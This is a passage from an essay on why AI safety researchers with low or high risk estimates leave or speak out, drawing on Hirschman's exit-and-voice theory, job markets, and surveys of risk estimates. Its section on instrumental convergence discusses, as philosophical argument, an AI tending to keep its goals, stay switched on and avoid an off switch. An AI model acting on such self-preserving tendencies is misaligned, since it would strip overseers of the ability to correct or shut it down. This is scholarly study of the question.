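Zarkesh thought Anthropic's work was more harmful, and its rivals less dangerous, than his colleagues believed. In his account, the second opinion was especially hard to hold there because Anthropic justifies building powerful models partly by its distrust of everyone else who might build them, so an employee who comes to trust OpenAI more has to worry more about their own work. He wrote that he hadn't seen the full extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. If he is right, a company can discourage some low estimates of risk without threatening anybody.

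### Protesting, or expecting to do more elsewhere

After Adler's announcement, safety researchers argued on an online forum about what the OpenAI departures meant. One had the impression that only one or two safety staff had ever left a leading company to protest against its safety policies, and that those who did hadn't thought staying was a real option. Another counted about six people who, when announcing their exits, had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk quite strongly by normal professional standards. The first replied that at least two of the six had given other reasons for leaving, and that people often leave because they expect to achieve more elsewhere.

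Some of this disagreement was about wording, since a person can leave for one reason and use the departure to protest something else. One former employee then said that distrust of OpenAI's leaders was a significant reason for leaving, but bad safety policies were not. If the policies had been the reason, this person would have checked the company's security measures more carefully and objected to them internally first.

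That explanation matters more for Hirschman's theory than the count of six does. In the theory, people stay and complain because something specific might improve. Someone who no longer trusts the people in charge has little reason to suggest improvements to them, and may speak up only after leaving, to a different audience. In the decision model, distrust lowers *q*, the chance of persuading the decision-makers, but may not change the chance of persuading the public or a legislature.

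Researchers who wait until they are leaving to speak also avoid the risk of dismissal. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she opposed a version of ChatGPT that would allow pornographic content. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the accusation false. Colleagues who heard only that she objected and then lost her job might well decide not to raise their own objections until they leave.

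### Why these exits were louder

The decision model already predicts a difference between the two groups, because a worried researcher has more to gain from persuading people than a sceptic does. With the same invented numbers for salary and chance of success, the worried researcher speaks out after leaving and the sceptic doesn't.

Coxon's account fits this. He told ABC News that he hadn't hoped for any big response, but he spoke anyway. But Hitzig wrote a long essay about advertising, which presumably seemed less important to her than extinction does to Coxon. After leaving Epoch, the founders of Mechanize kept arguing that the risk is low. People evidently also speak out when less is at stake, particularly when they have a reputation or a company to defend.

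Journalists also make it easier to be heard with a warning. Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and Lambert (2026) treats this as normal practice in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. Lambert, an AI researcher who considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, thinks the story spread because fear attracts an audience and because that summer's security incidents and mathematical breakthroughs had made people readier to listen. According to paddo, this resignation stood out because colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Both explanations could be right, and neither has much to do with what Coxon intended.

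Press interest seems to explain how widely a statement spreads better than why someone makes it. Sharma wanted to leave quietly but was invited onto podcasts and news programmes. A researcher who resigned with a letter saying that everything would probably be fine could expect few such invitations. That expectation might discourage some sceptics from writing a letter, but the lack of coverage would also mean that outsiders had missed some of the letters sceptics did write.

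Both kinds of leaver face hostility, but from different people. Lambert describes an outpouring of support for Coxon from better-established researchers. According to Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, people apparently on the political right spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Most of these attacks came from strangers. By contrast, the campaigner who called a founder of Mechanize a traitor belonged to the circle where the founder had worked. Sceptics who speak up may therefore be more likely than worried researchers to lose old friends.

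Savings are a poor explanation for why one group would speak out more than the other. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, but he still held equity in OpenAI. Mills suggests that people who left earlier had probably waited until their shares vested. Such money makes it easier to resign and to risk upsetting future employers, but sceptical engineers at the same companies hold the same kind of shares.

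The biggest problem with the comparison is that the two groups have different outside options. After his posts Coxon could presumably still have found a pretraining job somewhere, but he thought such work was gambling with people's lives, so his realistic options were all outside the industry. A sceptic with an identical CV could in good conscience accept an offer from any AI company. Coxon therefore gave up a lot by leaving, and he left because his job had come to seem so much worse.

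Coxon's case is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of being able to leave easily than it first appears. He also had no new manager to please, and neither, as far as is known, did Adler, Sharma or Zarkesh. Leike is the better test, since he took a senior job at a rival and criticised his old employer anyway. But even he had an advantage that many sceptics lack, because criticism of OpenAI's safety record was unlikely to embarrass Anthropic. A sceptic who joined Anthropic and then wrote that the company exaggerates the danger would be contradicting their new employer.

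### The people nobody counts

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. The forum user who remembered public criticism named about six critics, some of whom left after August. Unless the original group was very small, many of those who left said nothing in public. Some may have left for family reasons or money, but it would be surprising if none of them thought OpenAI was being careless.

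Even famous people can be hard to classify. Ilya Sutskever led the safety team with Leike and left at about the same time. Nolan wrote in 2025 that Sutskever hadn't publicly criticised OpenAI's approach, although he was reportedly a driving force behind the board's brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023. That was a very forceful form of voice, but a search for resignation letters would miss it. Tom Cunningham, an economist, reportedly told OpenAI colleagues in an internal message that the company had become reluctant to publish research critical of AI. Without a leak, he would look like another person who changed jobs. In the week of Sharma's letter, two co-founders of xAI left within 24 hours and at least five other staff announced their departures. Outsiders could only guess at the reasons for most of these exits.

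Whether a departure seems silent can depend on when someone looks. Zarkesh's looked like an ordinary change of job in October 2026 but was international news by December. Some people whose exits look silent now may publish a letter next year, and some who have spoken publicly may stop, as Sharma intended to.

Worried researchers can also be heard more than sceptics when both groups are equally willing to speak. Suppose that 20 worried researchers and 5 sceptics leave an organisation, and that 40% of each group publish their reasons, producing eight warnings and two sceptical essays. If newspapers cover half of the warnings and neither of the essays, their readers will see four worried leavers and no sceptics. These numbers are invented, but safety organisations do mostly recruit worried people, so the groups are unlikely to be the same size. A larger number of public warnings therefore doesn't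 establish that worried researchers are more likely than sceptics to speak up.

### Moving between rivals

Hirschman's 1970 book describes an industry in which every firm's product has the same fault. Dissatisfied customers switch from one firm to another, looking for a better product that nobody makes. Each firm gains about as many customers as it loses, so no manager sees sales fall. If there were only one firm, the customers would have to complain. Competition can thus protect all the firms from pressure, even if none of them planned it.

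Coxon acted like such a customer. He left OpenAI for Anthropic, decided that Anthropic was in the same race for different reasons, and protested publicly only when he gave up on the industry. If all the leading companies share the fault of racing, a researcher can't escape it by moving from one to another. The researcher may spend a year or two feeling hopeful about the new employer, while the old one has one fewer critic.

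But researchers don't move evenly between the labs. Leike and Coxon both left OpenAI for Anthropic, whose founders had also come from OpenAI, and Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic at all. OpenAI loses people who would have objected, much as Hirschman's public school loses its most demanding parents, and Anthropic gains them. Hubinger and Marks could agree with Coxon in public partly because many of their colleagues thought the same, and Amodei's response suggests that their employer didn't mind very much.

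Gathering worried people in one company may increase the pressure there to test models carefully. It seems less likely to increase the pressure to stop competing, if Zarkesh is right that the company's staff justify their work by distrusting everyone else. His letter credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving capabilities researchers to safety work. These came in a year of frightening incidents and intense public attention, so they are weak evidence that worried staff could have won them without those conditions.

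Sceptics probably sort themselves by employer too. One who is tired of arguing with worried colleagues can move to a company where most people already agree, and a worried researcher can make the opposite move. The industry still has the same number of people holding each view, but each company has fewer who will contradict their colleagues. Employees can avoid this problem by addressing all the companies at once, as the 1,300 signatories of the July letter did, since a signatory who joins a rival still works for a company the letter addressed. Sceptical staff don't seem to have organised anything similar.

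## Philosophers and policy staff: what leaving costs them and whether they argue more

Coxon, Leike and the founders of Mechanize could all expect to find other well-paid work. If being able to leave easily keeps sceptics quiet, people with worse alternatives should argue more. Philosophers and policy staff seem a natural group to check, because many of them work on AI risk and few could train a large model. Most philosophers do have worse alternatives, but the few who specialise in AI and a good many policy staff may not, in which case the comparison doesn't work for them.

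### Academic jobs in philosophy

A philosopher who leaves a safety organisation would naturally look for a university post, but there are too few of these. American universities award about 450 philosophy doctorates a year, according to the official survey cited in *How Many People Are Applying for Philosophy Jobs?* by Charles Lassiter, a philosopher at Gonzaga University who tracks the market. His averages in *Secondary job cycle January June 2024* add up to 217 advertisements a year for tenure-track jobs, which normally become permanent after about six years if the university approves, and 302 for fixed-term jobs. The advertisements come from several countries but the doctorates only from the United States, so comparing these numbers understates the shortage.

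Lassiter (2025), in *How Many People Applied for Academic Philosophy Jobs in 2024?*, asked 229 hiring committees how many applications they had received. The 72 that replied reported an average of 137.5. One post drew 638 applicants, while a one-year sabbatical replacement drew seven. An applicant's chance of getting a job is better than one in 137, because most people apply for many. Jennings (2026), in *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords*, also finds that the placement of new doctorates in permanent academic jobs looks steady. Still, a philosopher who resigns can't count on finding another post.

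Philosophers who work on AI have better prospects. In *AI in the philosophy job market* (2026), Lassiter found that the share of job advertisements mentioning AI or a related term rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. If the total number of advertisements stayed near its average of roughly 520, that is about 80 jobs a year. He thinks the figure for any one year could be off by 10 to 15%. Many of these jobs are for people who study the ethics of algorithms or the nature of minds, so a specialist in catastrophic risk wouldn't suit all of them.

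A new assistant professor of philosophy in the United States earns very roughly $70,000 to $90,000. A computer scientist quoted in Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) says that corporate research jobs can pay people with doctorates up to five times a professor's salary. A philosopher who leaves a nonprofit for a university may therefore take a pay cut, while an engineer who leaves for a company usually gets a raise.

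### After two Oxford institutes closed

Oxford used to have two institutes where a philosopher could work full-time on advanced AI and the long-term future. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down* reports that in late 2023 the university's Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025.

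The closures removed two obvious employers, but the better-known philosophers seem to have found other work in the same area. Several people shown as staff in the Global Priorities Institute's list of publications have new posts. Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas lead a research group at the London School of Economics (LSE), and Christian Tarsney is on the core team of a project on artificial consciousness at the University of Toronto. Adam Bales works at Google DeepMind, and Patrick Butlin works at Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have interests of their own. Junior researchers on short contracts probably had a harder time, but outsiders can't easily trace them.

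The LSE group started with $5.3 million from the foundation Good Ventures, and the Toronto project has a large grant from Longview Philanthropy. Both were hiring postdoctoral researchers in October 2026, according to *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026). If each researcher cost $130,000 a year, including overheads, the LSE money would pay for about eight people for five years.

A philosopher who moves between these institutions may still be subject to the same donor's opinions. Good Ventures has also supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy gave away, and Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for the Global Priorities Institute's running costs. Someone who moved from Oxford to the LSE group therefore still depended largely on the same fortune. If that donor disliked scepticism about AI risk, a philosopher would have few other places to work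 in the field. But some of the best-known sceptical papers came from the Oxford institute, which suggests that the donor tolerated such scepticism.

### Philosophers at AI companies

In 2026 newspapers reported that AI companies were hiring philosophers. The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them". The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* mentions six-figure salaries and repeats Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed the rules for ChatGPT. That number is plausible only if most of them were occasional advisers.

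The news site Daily Nous's list *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), with readers' additions, includes 15 people with graduate training in philosophy who work at Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Some work on subjects close to safety, such as Harvey Lederman, who announced in the summer that he was joining Anthropic to work on alignment and the character of its models. Others work on policy or copyright. The list must be incomplete, but even if the true number were three times as high, it would equal only a tenth of the philosophy doctorates that American universities award in a year.

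The philosopher Luciano Floridi was exaggerating when he told The Economist that philosophy departments were "haemorrhaging" staff. Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) calls this obvious nonsense, because there are still far more people with philosophy doctorates than jobs for them. That is right about the profession as a whole, but companies have mostly picked people who had already written about AI, as philosophers in AI safety do. Their chance of an offer must be well above the profession's average, though it also depends on their other skills. One Daily Nous reader, about to finish a doctorate in AI ethics and governance, found that most suitable jobs at AI companies required hands-on programming.

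Tenured professors can normally keep their jobs until they retire, and the post is the hardest thing to replace if they give it up. Lisa Miracchi Titus was a tenured associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania and now works on AI policy at Meta. A typical post draws more than a hundred applicants, so she might struggle to get a comparable one again. Lederman has been on leave from the University of Texas while teaching at New York University, and says he will go on teaching. Leave of this kind can make it much easier to quit a company, since a professor who dislikes working there can return to the university.

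### Where policy staff can go

Policy staff draft rules, advise legislators and officials, or represent an employer to governments. Their job options depend heavily on where they work now and what they trained in.

Government advisers may gain more from moving to an AI company than an engineer at METR would. The main pay scale for American civil servants stops just below $200,000 a year in Washington. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. Some government specialists could apply, since Axios notes that such research roles call for practical knowledge of biology or explosives as well as coding. Axios also concludes that talent is flocking to companies instead of government.

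Pay for communications work is another clue to what companies will pay people who don't build models. *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists* (Angelo, 2026) describes companies hiring people to defend AI against growing public distrust. If a government adviser earning $160,000 could get $300,000 in a company's policy team, the $140,000 raise would be nearly twice the METR researcher's salary gain from moving to Anthropic in the earlier example, though that researcher also received valuable shares.

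Lawyers can leave policy work for large American law firms, which have paid new associates at least $225,000 since late 2023. Universities offer them far fewer openings. TaxProf Blog's *Prof. Lawsky's Entry-Level Hiring Report (2025-2026)* (2026) lists 105 tenure-track hires reported by 75 American law schools that year, above the long-run average of 92 but below the recent average of 122.

Political scientists have had a worse year. The American Political Science Association's *2026 6-Month APSA eJobs Report* (2026) found that the academic job market was still shrinking, mostly because universities advertised fewer non-tenure-track jobs. A political scientist at a think tank who wants to keep doing research therefore has weaker alternatives than a lawyer there, even if they write the same kind of report.

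Policy staff also have contacts who will return their calls, an asset that salary scales and CVs don't show well and that can quickly lose part of its value. The economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in about 24% less revenue after that senator left office. Employers pay for contacts while they are fresh, so an official who wants to profit from them has a reason to move soon. But American law delays this by barring senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave.

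A low risk estimate may even improve a policy adviser's job prospects outside the safety field. Companies and trade associations that oppose strict rules have reason to hire someone who knows the field and thinks it exaggerates the risk. Such a person could leave a safety nonprofit and get paid for the opinion that made the old job uncomfortable. Such job offers might produce more public argument, although listeners would have reason to ask who was paying for it.

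Young philosophers with no technical training therefore do have narrower options, as do political scientists who want academic careers. Lawyers with Washington contacts don't, and neither do the few philosophers whom AI companies now want to hire.

### Forced to argue, or afraid to

When people do have few other job options, the silencing prediction is that they will argue because they can't leave, and the leverage prediction is that they will keep quiet because they can't risk losing the job.

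Tenure helps to separate the effect of fearing dismissal from the effect of having nowhere else to go. A tenured philosopher can publish an unpopular argument with little risk of dismissal, but can't leave any more easily than before. If fear keeps philosophers quiet, they should become bolder when they get tenure. If having nowhere else to go is enough to make people argue, untenured philosophers should already be arguing, and tenure should change little.

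Philosophers also change in other ways around the time they get tenure. They have more of a reputation, often more students to support, and perhaps a settled habit of writing what their colleagues like. A comparison of their outspokenness before and after tenure would therefore need to include philosophers at the same stage who work on other subjects, to show how much outspokenness changes in any case.

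Tenure also protects less than people tend to assume. It doesn't guarantee grants or invitations, and a university can still close a whole department. In *The AI era is exactly the wrong time to be closing a philosophy programme*, Keohane objects to a proposal of this kind at Dundee. British universities stopped giving new staff American-style tenure in the late 1980s, and grant-funded research institutes mostly offer fixed-term contracts.

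In the decision model, tenure brings *d* close to zero, so the philosopher who fell silent at a 60% chance of dismissal would speak up again. A paper in a good journal also helps a philosopher's career even if it persuades nobody, so the cost of arguing, *c*<sub>0</sub>, may be negative. Philosophers might therefore argue more than engineers for a reason unrelated to how easily they can leave.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

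David Thorstad has probably published the most sustained academic criticism of the case for high risk from AI. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the idea that an AI able to improve itself would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He assumes for the sake of argument that machines could reach roughly human ability, and questions whether their abilities would then grow as fast as the hypothesis requires.

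The required growth is extraordinarily fast. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad points out that even doubling every two years, which is fast by most standards, would take 20 years to produce a thousandfold increase. Many things grow rapidly for a while and then slow down. A famous 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

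Thorstad adds that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put in vastly more money and labour, as each unit of research became 18 times less productive. He expects self-improving AI to run into the same problem, along with physical limits and slow steps that hold up the rest of the work.

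The chip example can also support the other side. Chips kept improving for four decades because research effort grew fast enough to make up for the harder problems. If AI systems can do research, companies can add researchers by running more copies, and research effort could grow much faster than any human workforce. *Rebooting the singularity* defends the hypothesis against recent philosophical critics and devotes roughly half its length to empirical evidence. The dispute is largely about whether automated research effort can grow faster than ideas become scarce. Anthropic and other AI companies are now trying to find out, because they want their systems to improve their successors.

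Thorstad has argued his sceptical case with neither a safe job nor an easy job market to fall back on. When he released the paper in November 2022, he worked at the Global Priorities Institute, which depended on donors who cared a great deal about existential risk. The institute put the paper in its own series and published a plain-language account of it, Harris's *Summary*. Two of the 13 philosophy papers the institute lists under risks from AI are Thorstad's sceptical ones. He had moved to Vanderbilt University by the time a journal published the first, and he was still arguing in October 2025, when Haimes interviewed him in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He was then an assistant professor, a rank that normally comes before tenure.

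### Doubts about power-seeking

Another common argument for high risk is that almost any goal would give an AI reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and resist changes to its goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the idea, supposing that an AI's desires are random and asking which choices a rational agent with such desires would tend to favour.

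Gallow finds that an agent with random desires tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, keep its present desires intact, or give it more options later. To illustrate the last tendency, suppose one door leads to outcome A and another leads to a room where the agent can pick B or C. Each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so it takes the second door two times in three. He finds no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the results only weakly support a prediction of catastrophe.

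A defender of Bostrom could reply that the tendency grows with the number of options. If staying switched on led to 99 possible outcomes and being switched off led to one, the same reasoning would make the agent avoid the off switch 99 times in 100. But avoiding an off switch is very different from killing everyone, and real developers don't choose an AI's desires at random. The argument is strong only if developers' choices leave much of what an AI wants to chance.

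Gallow was a senior research fellow at the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy, part of Australian Catholic University, when he posted a draft of the paper for comment. He wrote it on a fellowship from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The center therefore paid for a paper that weakens one of the main arguments for a danger it considers grave.

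In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom treats as one. Power may help with most goals, but it doesn't follow that most intelligent agents will try to get it. A billion dollars would help with most human ambitions, yet few people try to steal that much. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the two main kinds of account supports its alarming conclusion.

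Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that rationality doesn't require an AI to keep its goals. An AI that stops wanting to win at chess isn't failing to pursue its goal, because it no longer has that goal. The natural reply is that the day before, the AI still wanted to win and could foresee that changing its goal would lead to defeat. Gallow's finding that agents tend to keep their desires also counts against them. The sceptics evidently check one another's premises as well as Bostrom's. This paper is also linked to the Global Priorities Institute, as the three met in a reading group led by Adam Bales.

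None of these papers gives a risk estimate, and a philosopher can reject one argument for danger while accepting others. Gallow could think that instrumental convergence is weak and still worry about AI-designed weapons. Anyone who classified all of these philosophers as lower-estimate dissenters would be guessing about some of them.

### How academics treat the popular objections

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda and colleagues (2025) note that much scepticism about the risk appears in the press and seldom gets careful academic treatment. They reconstruct three common objections and find all of them too weak to justify neglecting the danger. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, a claim they say lacks evidence. Another is that the problem lies in human weaknesses, which we should fix instead. They answer that advanced AI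 poses problems that other technologies don't.

Finally, they dispute the claim that humanity will have several separate chances to stop a disaster. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize relied on a similar claim when they argued that people would find and fix faults in moderately powerful systems. Several chances help only if people recognise them and act in time.

This paper does not dissent from high estimates, although its title could mislead a quick reader. But Swoboda and colleagues end by inviting better arguments against existential risk. A philosopher who has one can expect a journal to consider it and opponents to earn publications by replying, while a sceptical engineer usually can't count on either.

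### Policy staff in print

Few policy staff inside AI safety have published anything comparable. The clearest public arguments come from people whose employers already agreed with them, so they were not dissenting at work. Nick Clegg, while he was Meta's president of global affairs, told interviewers in 2023 that fears of AI had run ahead of the technology. Adam Thierer has criticised predictions of catastrophe while working at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation.

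The closest to an exception is a 2025 study from RAND, a large American research organisation that advises government. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues examined whether AI could exterminate humanity through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that this would be immensely difficult but that they couldn't rule it out. Their conclusion is more cautious than many safety researchers' would be, but it isn't a case for ignoring the risk.

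Policy staff may have doubts that they don't express publicly. A sceptical official can change a minister's mind with a memo that nobody outside government will see for decades. Civil servants usually need permission to publish on their own subject. Think tank reports often carry the organisation's name, so a junior analyst who disagrees with one may argue over the draft and then help present it.

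Company staff face similar checks even when they write as individuals. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) stresses that he speaks only for himself, but says he showed the post to both employers' communications staff before publishing it. Carlsmith is a philosopher who had spent nearly seven years writing openly about the dangers of AI. A policy manager whose job is to represent the company would have less freedom, and after disagreeing publicly might no longer be able to do that job well.

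### Comparing the professions

| Group | Likely price of exit | Public arguments for lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers and researchers | Often negative, unless they would lose valuable shares | Several, in essays, interviews and podcasts |
| Philosophers with tenure | High, but much lower with a leave of absence | Some may argue, but none of the main papers here clearly tests the effect of tenure |
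| Philosophers on fixed-term or tenure-track contracts | High for most, low for those whom AI companies want | Several detailed papers, including Thorstad's |
| Policy staff in government | Often negative for people with wanted expertise or contacts | Very few |
| Policy staff at think tanks and nonprofits | Varies with training, from negative for some lawyers to high for some political scientists | Few, mostly from organisations that already doubted the danger |
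| Policy staff at AI companies | Depends on shares and contacts | Some, usually in line with the employer's position |

The table fits Hirschman's theory for philosophers, who have a hard time leaving and have published the most careful sceptical arguments. Policy staff don't fit it, however easily they can leave. If they have few other options, the theory predicts that they would argue in public more than they do, and if they have many, they resemble engineers, who have argued more.

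Professional incentives explain the pattern at least as well. Universities hire and promote philosophers for publishing objections, and a paper that only agreed with Bostrom would be hard to publish. Employers pay policy staff to present a position that others can rely on. Engineers get credit for working systems, so a sceptical engineer may argue on a podcast, over lunch, or in a code review, where colleagues criticise each other's programs before using them, rather than in a paper. An engineer who writes in a code review that a test for deception doesn't measure deception has contributed to the debate about risk, but a search of published work won't find the comment.

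Comparing people within one profession would remove much of this problem. For example, the former staff of the Global Priorities Institute had similar training and published under similar rules until it closed. Some then went to universities, and at least one went to an AI company. If those at companies now publish fewer objections to the usual arguments that AI is dangerous than those at universities, the employer probably matters. But the group is so small that one person's change of interests could produce the same result.

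## Estimating how far departures shift the field's average risk estimate

Even if sceptics left AI safety twice as often as their colleagues, the field's average risk estimate might barely change. The shift depends on how many people leave in total and how far their estimates are from everyone else's. Nobody has measured how exit rates differ between people with high and low estimates, so any figure for the real field is a guess. But simple arithmetic can identify guesses that are implausibly large.

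### The average among those who stay

Sort the people in a field into groups by risk estimate. Each group has *n* members who all give the estimate *r*, and a share *s* of them stay. The average among everybody who stays is

average = Σ(*n* × *s* × *r*) / Σ(*n* × *s*),

where Σ means adding up over the groups. The top line adds together the estimates of all the people who stayed, and the bottom line counts those people.

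Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 1,000 people, of whom 400 put the risk at 2%, 400 at 10% and 200 at 50%. The average estimate is therefore 14.8%. Each year 20% of the first group leave, 10% of the second and 5% of the third. The last column of the table instead uses exit rates of 8%, 7% and 5%, to represent a profession with fewer outside jobs.

| Risk estimate | At the start | After five years, many outside jobs | After five years, few outside jobs |
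|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 131 | 264 |
| 10% | 400 | 236 | 278 |
| 50% | 200 | 155 | 155 |
| **People left** | 1,000 | 522 | 697 |
| **Mean** | 14.8% | 19.8% | 15.9% |
| **Median** | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The mean rises in both cases even though nobody has changed their mind. It rises by five points in the first case because the most worried group, despite shrinking, now makes up 30% of the field instead of 20%. In the second case it rises by only about one point.

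The shift also equals the covariance of *r* and *s* across people, divided by the average *s*. If everyone is equally likely to stay, the covariance is zero, so half the field could leave without changing the average. High turnover shifts the average only if people's chances of staying are correlated with their risk estimates.

The median, the estimate of the person in the middle, would not show the change for years. If the first set of exit rates continued and nobody new joined, it would stay at 10% for 15 years and then jump to 50% in the sixteenth. The share of people who say 2% is a better warning sign, because it falls from 40% to 25% in five years. The choice of which figure to quote matters because these figures now reach a large audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions of people learned that leading researchers put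 the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more.

The five-point rise also requires 48% of the field to leave within five years. Among the alumni of the MATS training programme whose careers Ryan Kidd could trace, about 20% were no longer working on AI safety. If 200 of the 1,000 people leave and all of them say 2%, the mean rises to 18.0%. If people who say 2% are only twice as likely to leave as everyone else, it rises to 15.7%, less than one point above its starting value. So departures alone can't explain a very high average unless turnover is much higher than the MATS figure or opinions are more spread out than in the example.

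### Newcomers and people who change their minds

Real organisations replace the people they lose. Suppose the field in the example hires someone for every person who leaves, and the newcomers hold the same mix of views as the original 1,000. After five years the mean is 18.3% instead of 19.8%.

Hiring slows the drift but doesn't prevent it. In the long run, each group's size depends on how many people join it and how long they stay. People who put the risk at 2% stay for five years on average, those who put it at 10% stay for ten, and those who put it at 50% stay for twenty. The average estimate eventually settles at 24.4%, although every new intake averages 14.8%. A research director who checks only that new recruits have varied opinions would miss the drift.

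A fast-growing field is different because most of its members arrived recently. If 1,000 newcomers join the 522 people who stayed, and the newcomers average 9.2% (for example, 60% of them estimate 2%, 30% estimate 10% and 10% estimate 50%), the combined mean is 12.9%, lower than at the start. If the newcomers average 24.4%, the combined mean is 22.8%. In this example, the newcomers' opinions affect the mean more than five years of uneven departures do.

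Changes of mind can shift the mean as much as departures do. If 66 of the 155 remaining people who say 50% lower their estimate to 10%, the mean returns to 14.8%. If 66 of those who say 10% raise their estimate to 50% instead, the mean rises to about 24.9%, doubling the shift caused by the departures.

People can also change their risk estimates substantially without changing their view of how dangerous any particular AI system is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within some five-year period before 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If someone accepts both figures, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75%, their overall estimate doubles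 from 4% to 8%. A year of startling AI results in mathematics could raise many people's estimates in this way at the same time.

### What surveys of the field have found

In May 2021 a researcher at MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 (38%) answered. They worked mainly at MIRI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%. The other was how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The mean answer was about 40% and the median 30%.

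This survey reached some leavers, since the researcher wrote directly to people who had recently left OpenAI, but the results by employer don't show them separately. They may also have stayed in safety work after leaving OpenAI, so their answers would be little evidence of what sceptics who left safety work think.

Another survey of much the same community, with 75 respondents, asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The mean was 23% and the median 10%, even though this question included deliberate misuse, which should have made the answers higher. One likely reason the answers were lower than in the first survey is that MIRI staff made up a smaller share of respondents. Their mean answer to the 2021 question about AI systems was 80%, and they were five of the 27 people who named an employer in the first survey and one of 43 in the second. The second survey may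 also have drawn lower answers because it offered a list of probabilities with many more choices below 10% than above 90%.

The gap between those two means is about 17 points, more than three times the effect of five years of lopsided departures in the invented example. An analyst who treated the surveys as successive measurements of the same field would think opinion had changed enormously. Detecting the effect of departures requires asking the same people the same question in the same format.

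Non-response distorts an average in the same way as exit, and the formula covers it if *s* is the share who answer. Suppose that nobody has left the original field of 1,000, and that a survey gets replies from 30% of those who put the risk at 2%, 38% of those who put it at 10%, and 50% of those who put it at 50%. The response rate is about 37%, close to that of the 2021 survey, and the mean among the replies is 18.2% instead of the true 14.8%.

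In February 2026, 59 people who attended a meeting of leaders in the field gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean 34%, and the range 5% to 95%. A sceptic like Nora Belrose, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%, would have been well below that range, though the question as worded also covers causes other than AI. The organisers had invited people who work on existential risk, and one critic complained that they had favoured a particular circle of opinion. People with low estimates could be missing because they had left the field, had never joined it, or hadn't been invited.

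### Surveys of AI researchers in general

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses (10%). Despite the title, respondents rated their agreement with nine statements rather than giving probabilities. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, thought people could switch off a misbehaving system, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop its own drives, such as self-preservation.

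In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap is large, but only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship. Apparently just seven of them rated the statements, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh. The survey can show that opinion differs between these groups, but not by how much in the wider field.

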